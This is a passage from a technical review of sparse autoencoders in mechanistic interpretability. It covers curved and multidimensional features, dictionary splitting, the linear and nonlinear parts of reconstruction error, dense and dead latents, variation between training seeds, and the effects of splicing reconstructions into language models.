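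The analogy with SAEs is loose. An SAE limits the number of active latents, not the number of bits, and each active latent can hold a precise value. With k = 2 and two latents per component, one for each sign, an SAE could reproduce the two larger components exactly and drop the smallest. It would explain 99% of the variance but still have an output error of 0.9.

The Gaussian example also leaves out sparsity. A feature of size 10 that occurs on one token in a thousand has an average squared size of 0.1, the same as the smallest component. A TopK SAE would still use one of its active latents for this feature nearly every time it occurs, because it is probably among the largest features on those tokens. Low variance alone therefore doesn't put a direction in the error term. The SAE is most likely to drop directions along which activations vary by small amounts on many tokens.

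### Features that need more than one direction

So far each feature has had one direction and a varying size, but some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. In the activations of Mistral-7B, the names of the months form a ring, and so do the days of the week. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, moved an activation around such a ring, and the model's predictions of months or days changed accordingly. Bhalla and colleagues found similar shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for temperature, age and colour, and the output again changed smoothly as they moved the activation along the shape.

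A ring lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions with weights of either sign describe it fully. Latents cannot be negative, but three evenly spaced decoder directions also reach the whole plane if two latents may be active at once. If only one may be active, the reconstruction lies on a ray. The best approximation on a ray at an angle β to the activation has a relative error of sin β. To keep this within 10%, β can be at most 5.7°, so each ray covers 11.5° of the circle and the SAE needs 32 latents. Using one active latent per token instead of two therefore requires 29 more latents in total.

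Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Let a feature have q dimensions and a fixed length t, and let at most j latents represent it at a time, with j smaller than q. To keep the error below ε for every value of the feature, the number of decoder directions N has to satisfy

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((q−j)/j)

where C depends on q, j and how much of the subspace the feature fills, but not on ε. The proof compares areas. Any j decoder directions span at most j dimensions, and the points of the sphere that lie within ε of that span form a band with an area of at most a constant times (ε/t)^(q−j). N directions give no more than jNʲ such bands, and together these have to cover all values of the feature. For a ring with j = 1, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of directions. For a 16-dimensional feature, the exponent is 15 with one latent and 1 with eight. With 16 latents the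 problem disappears, because 16 perpendicular directions with weights of either sign are enough. The bound allows weights of either sign throughout, and since an SAE's latents cannot be negative, it needs at least as many directions.

The theorem assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A ring does this in its plane. A curve that winds through three dimensions, such as the helix of years that Bhalla and colleagues describe, does not, so the bound does not apply to it. The bound also concerns the feature value that is reconstructed worst, whereas training minimises the average error.

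The bound may not affect SAEs of ordinary size. In GPT-2, ten principal components explain 90% of the variance in one sample of SAE reconstructions of words about time, and Dalili and Mahdavi's SAEs for the model have an L0 of 30 or more. Such a feature needs many decoder directions only if other features leave fewer than ten active latents for it.

Their synthetic experiment creates this situation. Each input is the sum of four features, drawn from 256 features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. All features are equally frequent and have the same average squared length. A TopK SAE with k = 64 explained 92.6% of the variance of the 16-dimensional features, and about 32 latents supplied most of each one's reconstruction. An SAE with k = 32 explained only 47.1%, and its contributions were spread over about 647 latents, though some of these may belong to other features that overlap slightly with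 the subspace. The k = 32 SAE still explained at least 94% of the variance of the reported features with 12 or fewer dimensions.

The amount by which each active latent reduces the error helps to explain why the 16-dimensional features were represented poorly. If a feature has squared length 1 and 16 dimensions, each direction accounts for 1/16 of that on average, compared with 1/4 for a four-dimensional feature. Using an active latent for the 16-dimensional feature therefore tends to reduce the error least. When few latents may be active, an SAE can drop most of a feature that is as large and as frequent as the others, just because it is spread over more directions.

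### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

Even when enough latents may be active to cover every dimension of a feature, an L1 penalty favours splitting the feature across additional latents. For the activation (1, 1) with λ = 0.2, one latent along each axis gives a loss of 2 × (λ − λ²/4) = 0.38. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs a length of √2 with a loss of √2λ − λ²/4 ≈ 0.27. The diagonal latent adds nothing to the span, but it lowers the loss for activations near the diagonal because one active latent replaces two.

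Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this holds on average. They assume that the feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius t in its q-dimensional subspace, that the dictionary starts with q perpendicular directions, and that each input gets the best possible code, with weights of either sign. The penalty must also be small enough that some inputs keep all q coordinates after shrinkage (λ/2 < t/√q in the notation used here). Adding another unit direction in the subspace then strictly lowers the expected loss, unless it copies or reverses an existing one. This is because shrinkage leaves an error of λ/2 along every active axis, and a direction between the axes can reduce the error along several of them at once.

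The result concerns the loss and does not show that training reaches a split solution. It also does not cover TopK, which has no shrinkage to correct. Experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that the assumption of ideal codes matters too. When they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents divided up the circle. When they trained on toy features whose length also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not divide the features this way, and extra latents soon stopped helping. With ideal codes, extra directions should have helped at every radius. The encoder is a likely reason for the difference. A ReLU latent switches on when its score passes a fixed threshold, so it responds to a wider range of angles at greater lengths.

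Splitting one feature can push others out of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues treat the width as a budget. If feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and has a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ latents, the SAE should minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = m

A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, and a second doesn't help. For a curved feature, the loss may fall slowly with the number of latents n used for it, for example as n^(−β). If the feature is common enough, its thousandth latent can still reduce the loss more than the first latent for a rare feature. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the common curved features take up a growing share of the latents as the SAE gets wider, and the number of features found per latent tends to zero. In one simulation where only the most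 common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

### A decoder made of subspaces

If splitting comes from giving each latent one direction, giving it several should help. Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA arranges the latents in groups and keeps the s groups whose score vectors are longest. The weights within an active group can take any value, including negative ones, so the group can represent any vector in its subspace, not just those in a cone. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. They prove that, for a single feature spread uniformly over a sphere and a small enough penalty, the best solution uses one group for almost every input. They have not extended the proof to mixtures of features, where the encoder also has to pick the right groups.

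On GPT-2, they compared SASA with three SAE designs that use one direction per latent. All had 24,576 decoder directions and a target L0 of 120, which for SASA means 20 active groups of six directions. The table compares SASA with the best of the other three on each measure. Absorption occurs when the latents that normally represent a feature are inactive or too weak and other latents represent it instead. Member prediction is a classifier's accuracy at identifying, for example, which weekday a text mentions, using the code for at most six decoder directions.

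| Measure | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, ten families such as weekdays and countries | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Loss recovered after splicing | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Related values therefore end up together more often, but the reconstruction is slightly worse and the groups are harder to describe in words. The advantage also depends on the setting, since BatchTopK had less first-letter absorption than SASA at an L0 of 60. In addition, SASA received normalised activations and the other SAEs did not. Delisle and Tan's results show that a few extreme activations can change what an SAE learns, so some of the difference may come from the normalisation.

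On synthetic data, SASA still loses variance because only a few latents may be active, but it spreads that loss across features differently from TopK. With k = 32 and groups of eight, SASA explained 83% of the variance of the 16-dimensional features, compared with 47% for TopK. It explained less than TopK for the 12-dimensional features (84% against 94%) and the one-dimensional ones (92% against almost 100%).

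Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether a model uses these subspaces. In Mistral-7B, they picked the group that best detected month names and removed the activation's component in that group's eight-dimensional subspace. In prompts that called for a month name as the next word, the probability of one fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 86.1%. The model therefore relies on the group's subspace, though apparently not on it alone. They did not run the same test with latents of an ordinary SAE, so the experiment does not show that groups are better for interventions.

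### When a fixed set of latents captures a curved feature

Bhalla and colleagues start from the opposite question: when does an ordinary SAE represent a curved feature without splitting it? They say that an SAE captures a feature if one small, fixed set of latents reconstructs all its values. Their theorem concerns a feature that lies in a q-dimensional subspace, apart from a constant offset, and has these conditions:

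- q of the decoder directions span exactly this subspace.
- The cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary has an absolute value of at most μ, and μ is below 1/(2q − 1).
- The reconstruction error on the feature is at most a small number ε.

The same q directions then reconstruct every value of the feature with an error proportional to ε. Bhalla and colleagues assume that orthogonal matching pursuit, the step-by-step search described earlier, computes the code from the learned dictionary, so the theorem does not describe the code that the trained encoder produces.

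The limit on μ is 1/3 for a ring and about 0.05 for a ten-dimensional feature. Trained dictionaries often contain directions that are much closer together than this. In a published SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of decoder directions linked by cosine similarities of 0.5 or more, so this dictionary fails the condition even for a ring.

Orthogonal matching pursuit also allows negative weights, but an SAE's code does not. With non-negative weights, two perpendicular directions cover only a quarter of a ring centred on b_dec. Three evenly spaced directions cover all of it, but the cosine similarity between any two of them is −0.5, which again breaks the condition. The theorem therefore shows that a good search over a suitable dictionary can capture a curved feature, but it gives little reason to expect an ordinary SAE to do so.

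In experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, SAEs mostly did not capture shapes fully. They first trained TopK SAEs, which keep only k latents active per input, on mixtures of four known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. A compact set of latents described a shape best when k was about 4. Even then, the SAEs probably did not capture the shapes fully, because four of the shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, and four active latents can cover at most four. At a higher k, many redundant latents were active for each point on a shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

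They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, most with L0 targets of 64 to 256, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one by one and measured how much of the concept's variation the latents reconstructed together. This amount levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the concept's subspace. When the concept was the year, many of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade, but no small set of latents represented the year itself.

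These SAEs still preserved much of the geometry, because a good reconstruction has to. The reconstruction can therefore contain a direction that only a combination of latents represents. Changing one latent will then usually push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

### Quantities missing from the theory

Predicting which directions a particular SAE will leave out requires knowing the frequency, size and dimension of the model's features, and researchers train SAEs largely because they do not know these. Michaud and colleagues do not know α or β for a language model, so they leave open whether real SAEs miss many features because they use too many latents on common curved ones. They add that this may not happen in practice if the lengths of real features vary as in their second experiment.

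The calculations also describe the lowest possible loss, while a real SAE comes from one training run and has a one-pass encoder. Delisle and Tan trained with different random seeds and got almost the same loss with different latents, so the loss alone does not determine the dictionary.

Finally, reconstruction loss has no equivalent of the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 3 in the Gaussian example. It depends on how far and how often activations move along a direction, but not on how that movement affects later layers. We can therefore infer from theory that small, diffuse and high-dimensional features are likely to end up in the error term, but we have to measure whether the error terms of trained SAEs contain anything the model uses.

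## What trained SAEs fail to reconstruct

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that a linear function of the activation predicts a good part of the SAE's error. Pure noise would not be predictable from the activation, so trained SAEs tend to fail repeatedly in the same directions.

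### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and left out the first 200 positions, which are easier to reconstruct. This gave about 247,000 activations. They fitted two regressions on 150,000 of them and tested both on the rest:

‖e‖² ≈ a·h + constant

e ≈ Bh + constant

Here a is a vector of d numbers and B is a d-by-d matrix. The first regression predicts only the error's size, or norm, and the second predicts the whole error vector. The headline result is that a linear map predicts over 90% of the variance in the error's norm and about half of the error vector. Across SAEs, these figures range from 70% to 95% for the norm and from 15% to 72% for the vector. The norm is harder to predict in the first and last few layers, and the error vector is harder to predict in SAEs that are wider or have a higher L0.

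Shrinkage could explain part of this result, but not all of it. If an SAE returned 90% of every activation h, the error would be 0.1h, and B would predict it perfectly without revealing any missing direction. Reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, are about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point along h, but its cosine similarity with h is only about 0.5.

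Massive activations are also an unlikely cause. They often occur at the first position, which the experiment left out. Delisle and Tan also found that excluding the first principal component raises the fraction of variance unexplained in Gemma Scope and its counterpart for Llama by a median of only 2% to 5%.

Engels and colleagues also predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by the same constant for every token. For SAEs with an L0 of about 60 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the predictions were good, though less so when the widths were very different. Adding latents therefore reduces the error, but mostly the same tokens remain difficult to reconstruct.

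### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the error into two parts:

e = Bh + n

Engels and colleagues call Bh the linear error and the remainder n the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrinks as the SAE gets wider at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear error accounts for roughly the same share of the activation's variance. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error also falls somewhat.

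A natural explanation is that the linear error contains features that have no latent yet. If the model represents a feature along a direction u, perpendicular to everything else, and the dictionary lacks u, then the error contains (u·h)u, which is linear in h. This part of the error disappears once a wider SAE has a latent for u.

The nonlinear error can come from a feature the dictionary already has. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 3 equally often, and its JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2. The SAE returns 0, 0 and 3, so the errors are 0, 1 and 0. The best linear fit of the error to the feature's value explains less than 4% of the variance in the error, even though the decoder direction is exactly right.

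These examples do not show that linear error implies missing features. An activation may also have a dense part, which is present on every token and spread over many directions. If this part has its own subspace, a linear projection can isolate it, so it counts as linear error. Adding latents would not help much, because the SAE can still use only a few at a time. An extrapolation by Engels and colleagues hints at such a dense part. They fitted a curve to the total error of SAEs with an L0 of about 60, and the curve levels off above the nonlinear error. If the curve is right, some linear error would remain at any width.

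Missing features can also end up in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues built artificial activations in 4,000 dimensions, each the sum of about 100 out of 100,000 random directions. They simulated an imperfect SAE by leaving some of the directions out of the sum, so that the error consisted entirely of missing features. If this error had been fully linear, the reconstruction and the predicted error together would have explained all of the variance, however many directions were missing. That happened only when almost all or almost none of the directions were missing. When all are missing, the error is the whole activation, which the linear map B can copy, and when none are missing, there is no error. In between, the missing directions overlap with the present ones, and no linear map can fully separate them.

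A more realistic simulation gave better results. Engels and colleagues used an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, because they knew which latents these contained. They added noise either to these activations, to imitate a dense part, or to the SAE's reconstruction of them, to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of error correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The split therefore works if the model's features are arranged like an SAE's decoder directions, but not if they are arranged at random. Nobody knows the true arrangement, so a large linear error is a reason to look for missing features but does not prove that there are any.

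### Tests on the two parts

Engels and colleagues also compared the linear and nonlinear error by testing how well a linear regression predicts a vector's squared length. Suppose the vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each of which is either absent or present at a fixed size sᵢ along a direction yᵢ. With a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …, the dot product of a with the vector is the sum of sᵢ² over the features present, which is exactly the squared length. A linear regression should therefore predict the squared length of such a vector well. The regression was almost perfect for the activation itself, and better for the linear error than for the nonlinear error.

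In another test, they took the error from one SAE with about 16,000 latents, in which the linear and nonlinear parts were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs explained 46% of the variance in the linear error and 41% in the nonlinear error. The latents trained on the linear error were also about five percentage points easier to identify from automatic descriptions. These gaps are small. If the linear error consisted of features that the original SAE had no latents for, and the nonlinear error of something an SAE cannot learn, we would expect the new SAEs to explain more of the first and much less of the second.

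In the last test, adding each part of the error back into a spliced model improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error is no less harmful for its size than the linear error.

They then tried to reduce the nonlinear error, first by keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for a better code with the same number of active latents. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder's single pass therefore seems to cause little of that error, although a greedy search can miss the best code.

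The second attempt used SAEs trained on the components that add up to the residual stream at that layer, which are the stream at the previous layer and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in between. (Attention moves information between tokens, while an MLP processes each token separately.) The reconstructions of these components predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the whole error. The SAE's own reconstruction, ĥ, predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is hard to interpret because ĥ is part of the nonlinear error, n = h − ĥ − Bh.

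Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a small dense component for subspaces that resist sparse coding. Later work has looked at such subspaces directly.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

Most latents are active on far fewer than 1% of tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50%. These dense latents are hard to describe and might be accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed from the activations the subspace spanned by an SAE's latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, then trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

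Almost no dense latents appeared after the first removal, while many appeared after the control. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not make dense latents rarer. Dense latents therefore seem to come from the activations themselves, because if the training procedure alone were responsible, new ones should have formed in the remaining directions.

The control matched the number of latents, but probably not their variance. Latents active on so many tokens may well account for much more of the activation's variance than an equal number of rare ones, so part of the difference could come from removing more variance. Layer 25 is also the model's last layer, and Sun and colleagues report that dense latents become much more common just before the output. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the middle layers, where researchers more often intervene.

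Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and decoder directions. Since a latent's activation cannot be negative, a quantity that varies in both directions along a line needs two latents. Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder vectors by that of their decoder directions, so an exactly opposite pair scores 1. Most dense latents have a partner with a score above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. Each pair uses two dictionary latents, and often one of the k active latents allowed on a token, to represent a single coordinate.

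Some dense latents track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others raise the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. Another group of latents, which looks meaningless at first, has encoder vectors largely in directions that barely affect the output of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token. About 75% of the latents in this group are dense, and those make up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE.

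Removing the activation's component along one of these directions nevertheless changed the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction far more than removing the direction of a random latent did. This probably happens through the normalisation step before the unembedding. That step divides the activation by its size, so a component that the unembedding ignores can still shrink every other component by making the activation longer. When Sun and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed, most of the effect disappeared. Removing other directions in the group had almost no effect, so the model does not use all of them in this way.

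### Giving dense structure its own path

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, tried a dense component of the kind Engels and colleagues had proposed. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they trained an SAE in parallel with a linear path that passes the activation through only 24 numbers. The path's output can vary in at most 24 of the 2,304 dimensions, about 1%, but it has no sparsity limit. They tested it with BatchTopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation well on their own.

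The path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same L0, the remaining latents also did better on two tests of how well a few latents capture a known concept. The 24 dimensions mostly coincide with the top principal components and with individual coordinates that take extreme values, much like the directions Delisle and Tan found.

Deng and colleagues then removed the path's component from the activation, which raised the model's prediction loss 7.5-fold. Removing the top 24 principal components raised it only 2.8-fold. This difference is puzzling because they describe the two subspaces as geometrically almost identical. It may arise because a learned linear path doesn't have to be a projection. The path can measure the activation along one set of directions and write its output along another, so subtracting its output doesn't necessarily have the same effect as deleting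 a subspace.

The size of the effect also makes it hard to interpret. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing among them at random gives a loss of about 12.5 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). If the model's normal loss is above 1.7 nats, which is likely, a 7.5-fold rise makes the model worse than random guessing. Removing the component shows that the model depends heavily on it, but we can't tell what the component does from a model that has broken down completely.

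Ablating the 787 latents most closely aligned with the dense component raised the loss only 2.9-fold. Removing the component cut the accuracy of identifying a test question's subject from 98.7% to chance, while ablating 2,048 latents related to the subject hardly changed it. Deng and colleagues conclude that sparse dictionaries encode the component redundantly across a great many latents. An experimenter who ablates a few of these and sees no effect could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the information. These results come from one layer of one model, and the dense component may be larger or smaller in other models.

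### Dead latents and low-rank data

A dictionary can also fit the data badly because many of its latents never become active. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, relate these dead latents to the number of dimensions that the activations occupy. They measure this number by the effective rank. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the centred activations, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components, then

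pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is d if the activations vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one. It is about 60% of d for attention outputs across several model families, and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss takes 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

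The 90% figure is compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that a single direction holds 97% of the residual stream's variance in the same model. Wang and colleagues excluded activations of extreme length, and the effective rank is not very sensitive to a single large direction anyway. If one of 4,096 directions held 97% of the variance and the others shared the rest equally, the effective rank would still be 67% of d.

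In a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank have more dead latents. Wang and colleagues therefore initialised the latents in the subspace that the data occupy, by projecting random decoder directions onto the leading principal components and using the same vectors for the encoder. They also used SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates only the parameters with a non-zero gradient. Together, these changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with one million latents for attention outputs. With the new initialisation alone, many latents at this width were still dead.

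Wang and colleagues do not establish why low-rank data and dead latents occur together. Their result concerns what attention adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. They report only marginal gains where activations fill nearly all dimensions, but expect larger gains for residual streams on some narrow datasets. Most latents in the OpenVLA SAEs discussed earlier were dead, and these SAEs may be such a case because their data came from robot tasks.

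Dead latents do not by themselves imply missing directions. With 87% of a million latents dead, about 130,000 remain for 4,096 dimensions, more than enough to span the space. Reviving dead latents does not always improve reconstruction. Adding a loss term for them left fewer dead at the largest widths than using the new starting directions alone, but the reconstruction was worse.

### Different dictionaries with almost the same error

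Two SAEs with the same design and training data can reconstruct equally well with different latents. Researchers usually count a latent as shared between two runs if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other run. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30% of the latents for Llama-3-8B were shared between runs with different random seeds. Different training data can also change the dictionary, which matters for the refusal direction discussed later.

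For massive activations, Delisle and Tan prove that reconstruction cannot settle the choice. Suppose the activations are h = av, where v is a fixed direction and a is a varying number. They show that if d is at least 3, m at least 4 and k at least 2, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct h perfectly. The proof generalises the earlier example of two decoder directions whose sideways parts cancel. With u a direction perpendicular to v, the two now lie at an angle θ to either side of v:

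d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

For positive a, an activation of a/(2 cos θ) on each latent gives exactly av. Two more latents with the opposite directions handle negative a. A second SAE can do the same with another perpendicular direction u′ in place of u. The cosine similarity between any decoder direction of the first SAE and any of the second is then cos²θ or −cos²θ. At θ = 60°, the similarity is at most 0.25, so the two SAEs would share no latents, although both reconstruct every activation without error. The similarity approaches 0 as θ approaches 90°.

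The same construction shows why ablation can mislead about how important such latents are. Removing both active latents deletes h and gives a squared error of a². Removing only one gives a²/(4 cos²θ), because nothing cancels the remaining latent's component along u. At θ = 80° this is 8.3a², or 8.3 times the error from removing both.

The proposition only shows that these solutions exist, but Delisle and Tan found something similar in trained SAEs. The importance of each latent in the table comes from their ablations in a spliced model, and the last column is for the SAEs they trained with the first principal component removed.

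| Model | Variance along first component | Latents shared, whole dictionary | Shared, 50 most important | Shared, 50 most important, first component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each latent's contribution perpendicular to the first component, the loss rose 92% as much in Qwen and 97.5% as much in GPT-2 as when they removed the whole contribution. Most of the measured importance therefore came from disturbed cancellation, not from losing the first component.

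The problem does not occur in the table's Gemma model or in Gemma-2-9B. It is also absent in SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, which share at least 95% of their top 50 latents in every model tested with that design. Removing the first component has little effect on the share of latents that recur in the rest of the dictionary, which stays between 44% and 68%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the dictionary as a whole in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, and changed only the seed. On average, a latent from one run had a match in about 75% of the others. Most latents recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

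Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and their descriptions mention word fragments more often. To make up for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four random unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

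This can be true even though Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents in GPT-2 are the least reproducible. The latents that jointly rebuild the first component make up only about 2% of their GPT-2 dictionary, so a random sample of unstable latents would contain few of them. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility.

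Gerasimov and colleagues report that the unstable directions are not arbitrary. Their effective rank is 59% to 65% of d, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and they span similar subspaces across runs. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap substantially, so the overlap alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one run, which did almost equally well in another.

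Delisle and Tan compare such overlaps with chance, on a scale from 0 to 1, for latents noticeably aligned with the first component. The overlap was 0.68 in GPT-2, where random subspaces would give 0.59, and 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where they would give 0.04. Different runs agree on these subspaces more than chance would predict, but far from completely. Intervening on the subspace would depend less on the seed than intervening on one unstable latent, whose direction another run would probably not contain.

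Some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds may come from stopping training when the loss flattens. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but the decoders of different runs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Their average best cosine similarity levelled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries.

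### SAEs trained on random transformers

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

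They measured explained variance and tested how well a language model could describe the latents. The language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used only that description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activate the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often much lower for the control. In the smallest models, the descriptions distinguished trained from random networks to some extent.

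Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and that a random network may preserve or amplify this structure. An SAE could then describe a random network correctly by finding directions for individual tokens. Consistent with this, latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Neither explained variance nor the description scores measure this difference.

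## What happens when the reconstruction replaces the activation

Trained SAEs tend to leave out the same directions, but this doesn't show whether later layers use those directions. Splicing in the reconstruction tests this directly, because the rest of the model then runs without the error term.

### Comparing the error with random changes

Almost any change to an activation affects the output a little, so the damage from splicing needs a comparison. In March 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small either with their SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. The measure was the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the change, p, and after it, q:

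KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), summed over all tokens t in the vocabulary

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. On average over two million tokens, it was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstruction as for the random point, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological. When Gurnee changed only one token's activation, the divergence was still more than twice as large for the reconstruction, so a build-up of errors across tokens does not explain the gap.

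*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduces the gap between the effects of SAE errors and random changes of the same size, but attributes much of it to how the random changes were chosen. Gurnee's random changes were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations vary in only 10 of 100 dimensions and later layers respond only to those 10. An isotropic change has on average 10% of its squared length in those dimensions, while an SAE error that stays within them has all of it there. If the effect is proportional to this squared length, the error has ten times the effect of the random change, even though nothing about the error is unusual.

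Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried to correct for this by generating synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moving the original activation h towards them. Lee and Heimersheim consider this comparison flawed too, because moving h towards another point also subtracts part of h. They found that such changes affect the output more than changes that leave h in place. Their own baselines therefore use the difference between two other activations. In the table, s is a synthetic activation and x is a real one from another token.

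| Baseline | Direction of the change | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | any direction, all equally likely | whether the error does more harm than noise unrelated to the data |
| Synthetic difference | s − h | whether it does more harm than partly swapping h for a synthetic activation |
| Synthetic mixture | s₁ − s₂ | whether it does more harm than variation with the usual covariance |
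| Real mixture | x₁ − x₂ | whether it does more harm than a typical difference between two tokens |

With either mixture, the average KL divergence came much closer to that of the reconstruction. At layer 6 the two divergences were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

The synthetic mixture may have its own problem in GPT-2, where Delisle and Tan found 97% of the variance along a single direction because a few tokens have extreme values. If the covariance includes those tokens, most synthetic differences will point almost entirely along that direction. The real mixture is less affected, since most pairs of tokens contain no extreme value, and it gave almost the same result.

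The SAE's errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as ordinary variation of the same length. This is still disappointing, because an SAE that kept what the model uses and left out mostly noise should make errors that do less harm than a typical difference between two tokens. A closer comparison would give each token the error from another token, so that the random changes had the same lengths and covariance as real errors. Any remaining difference in harm would then have to come from the match between an error and its own token.

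### Error nodes in circuits

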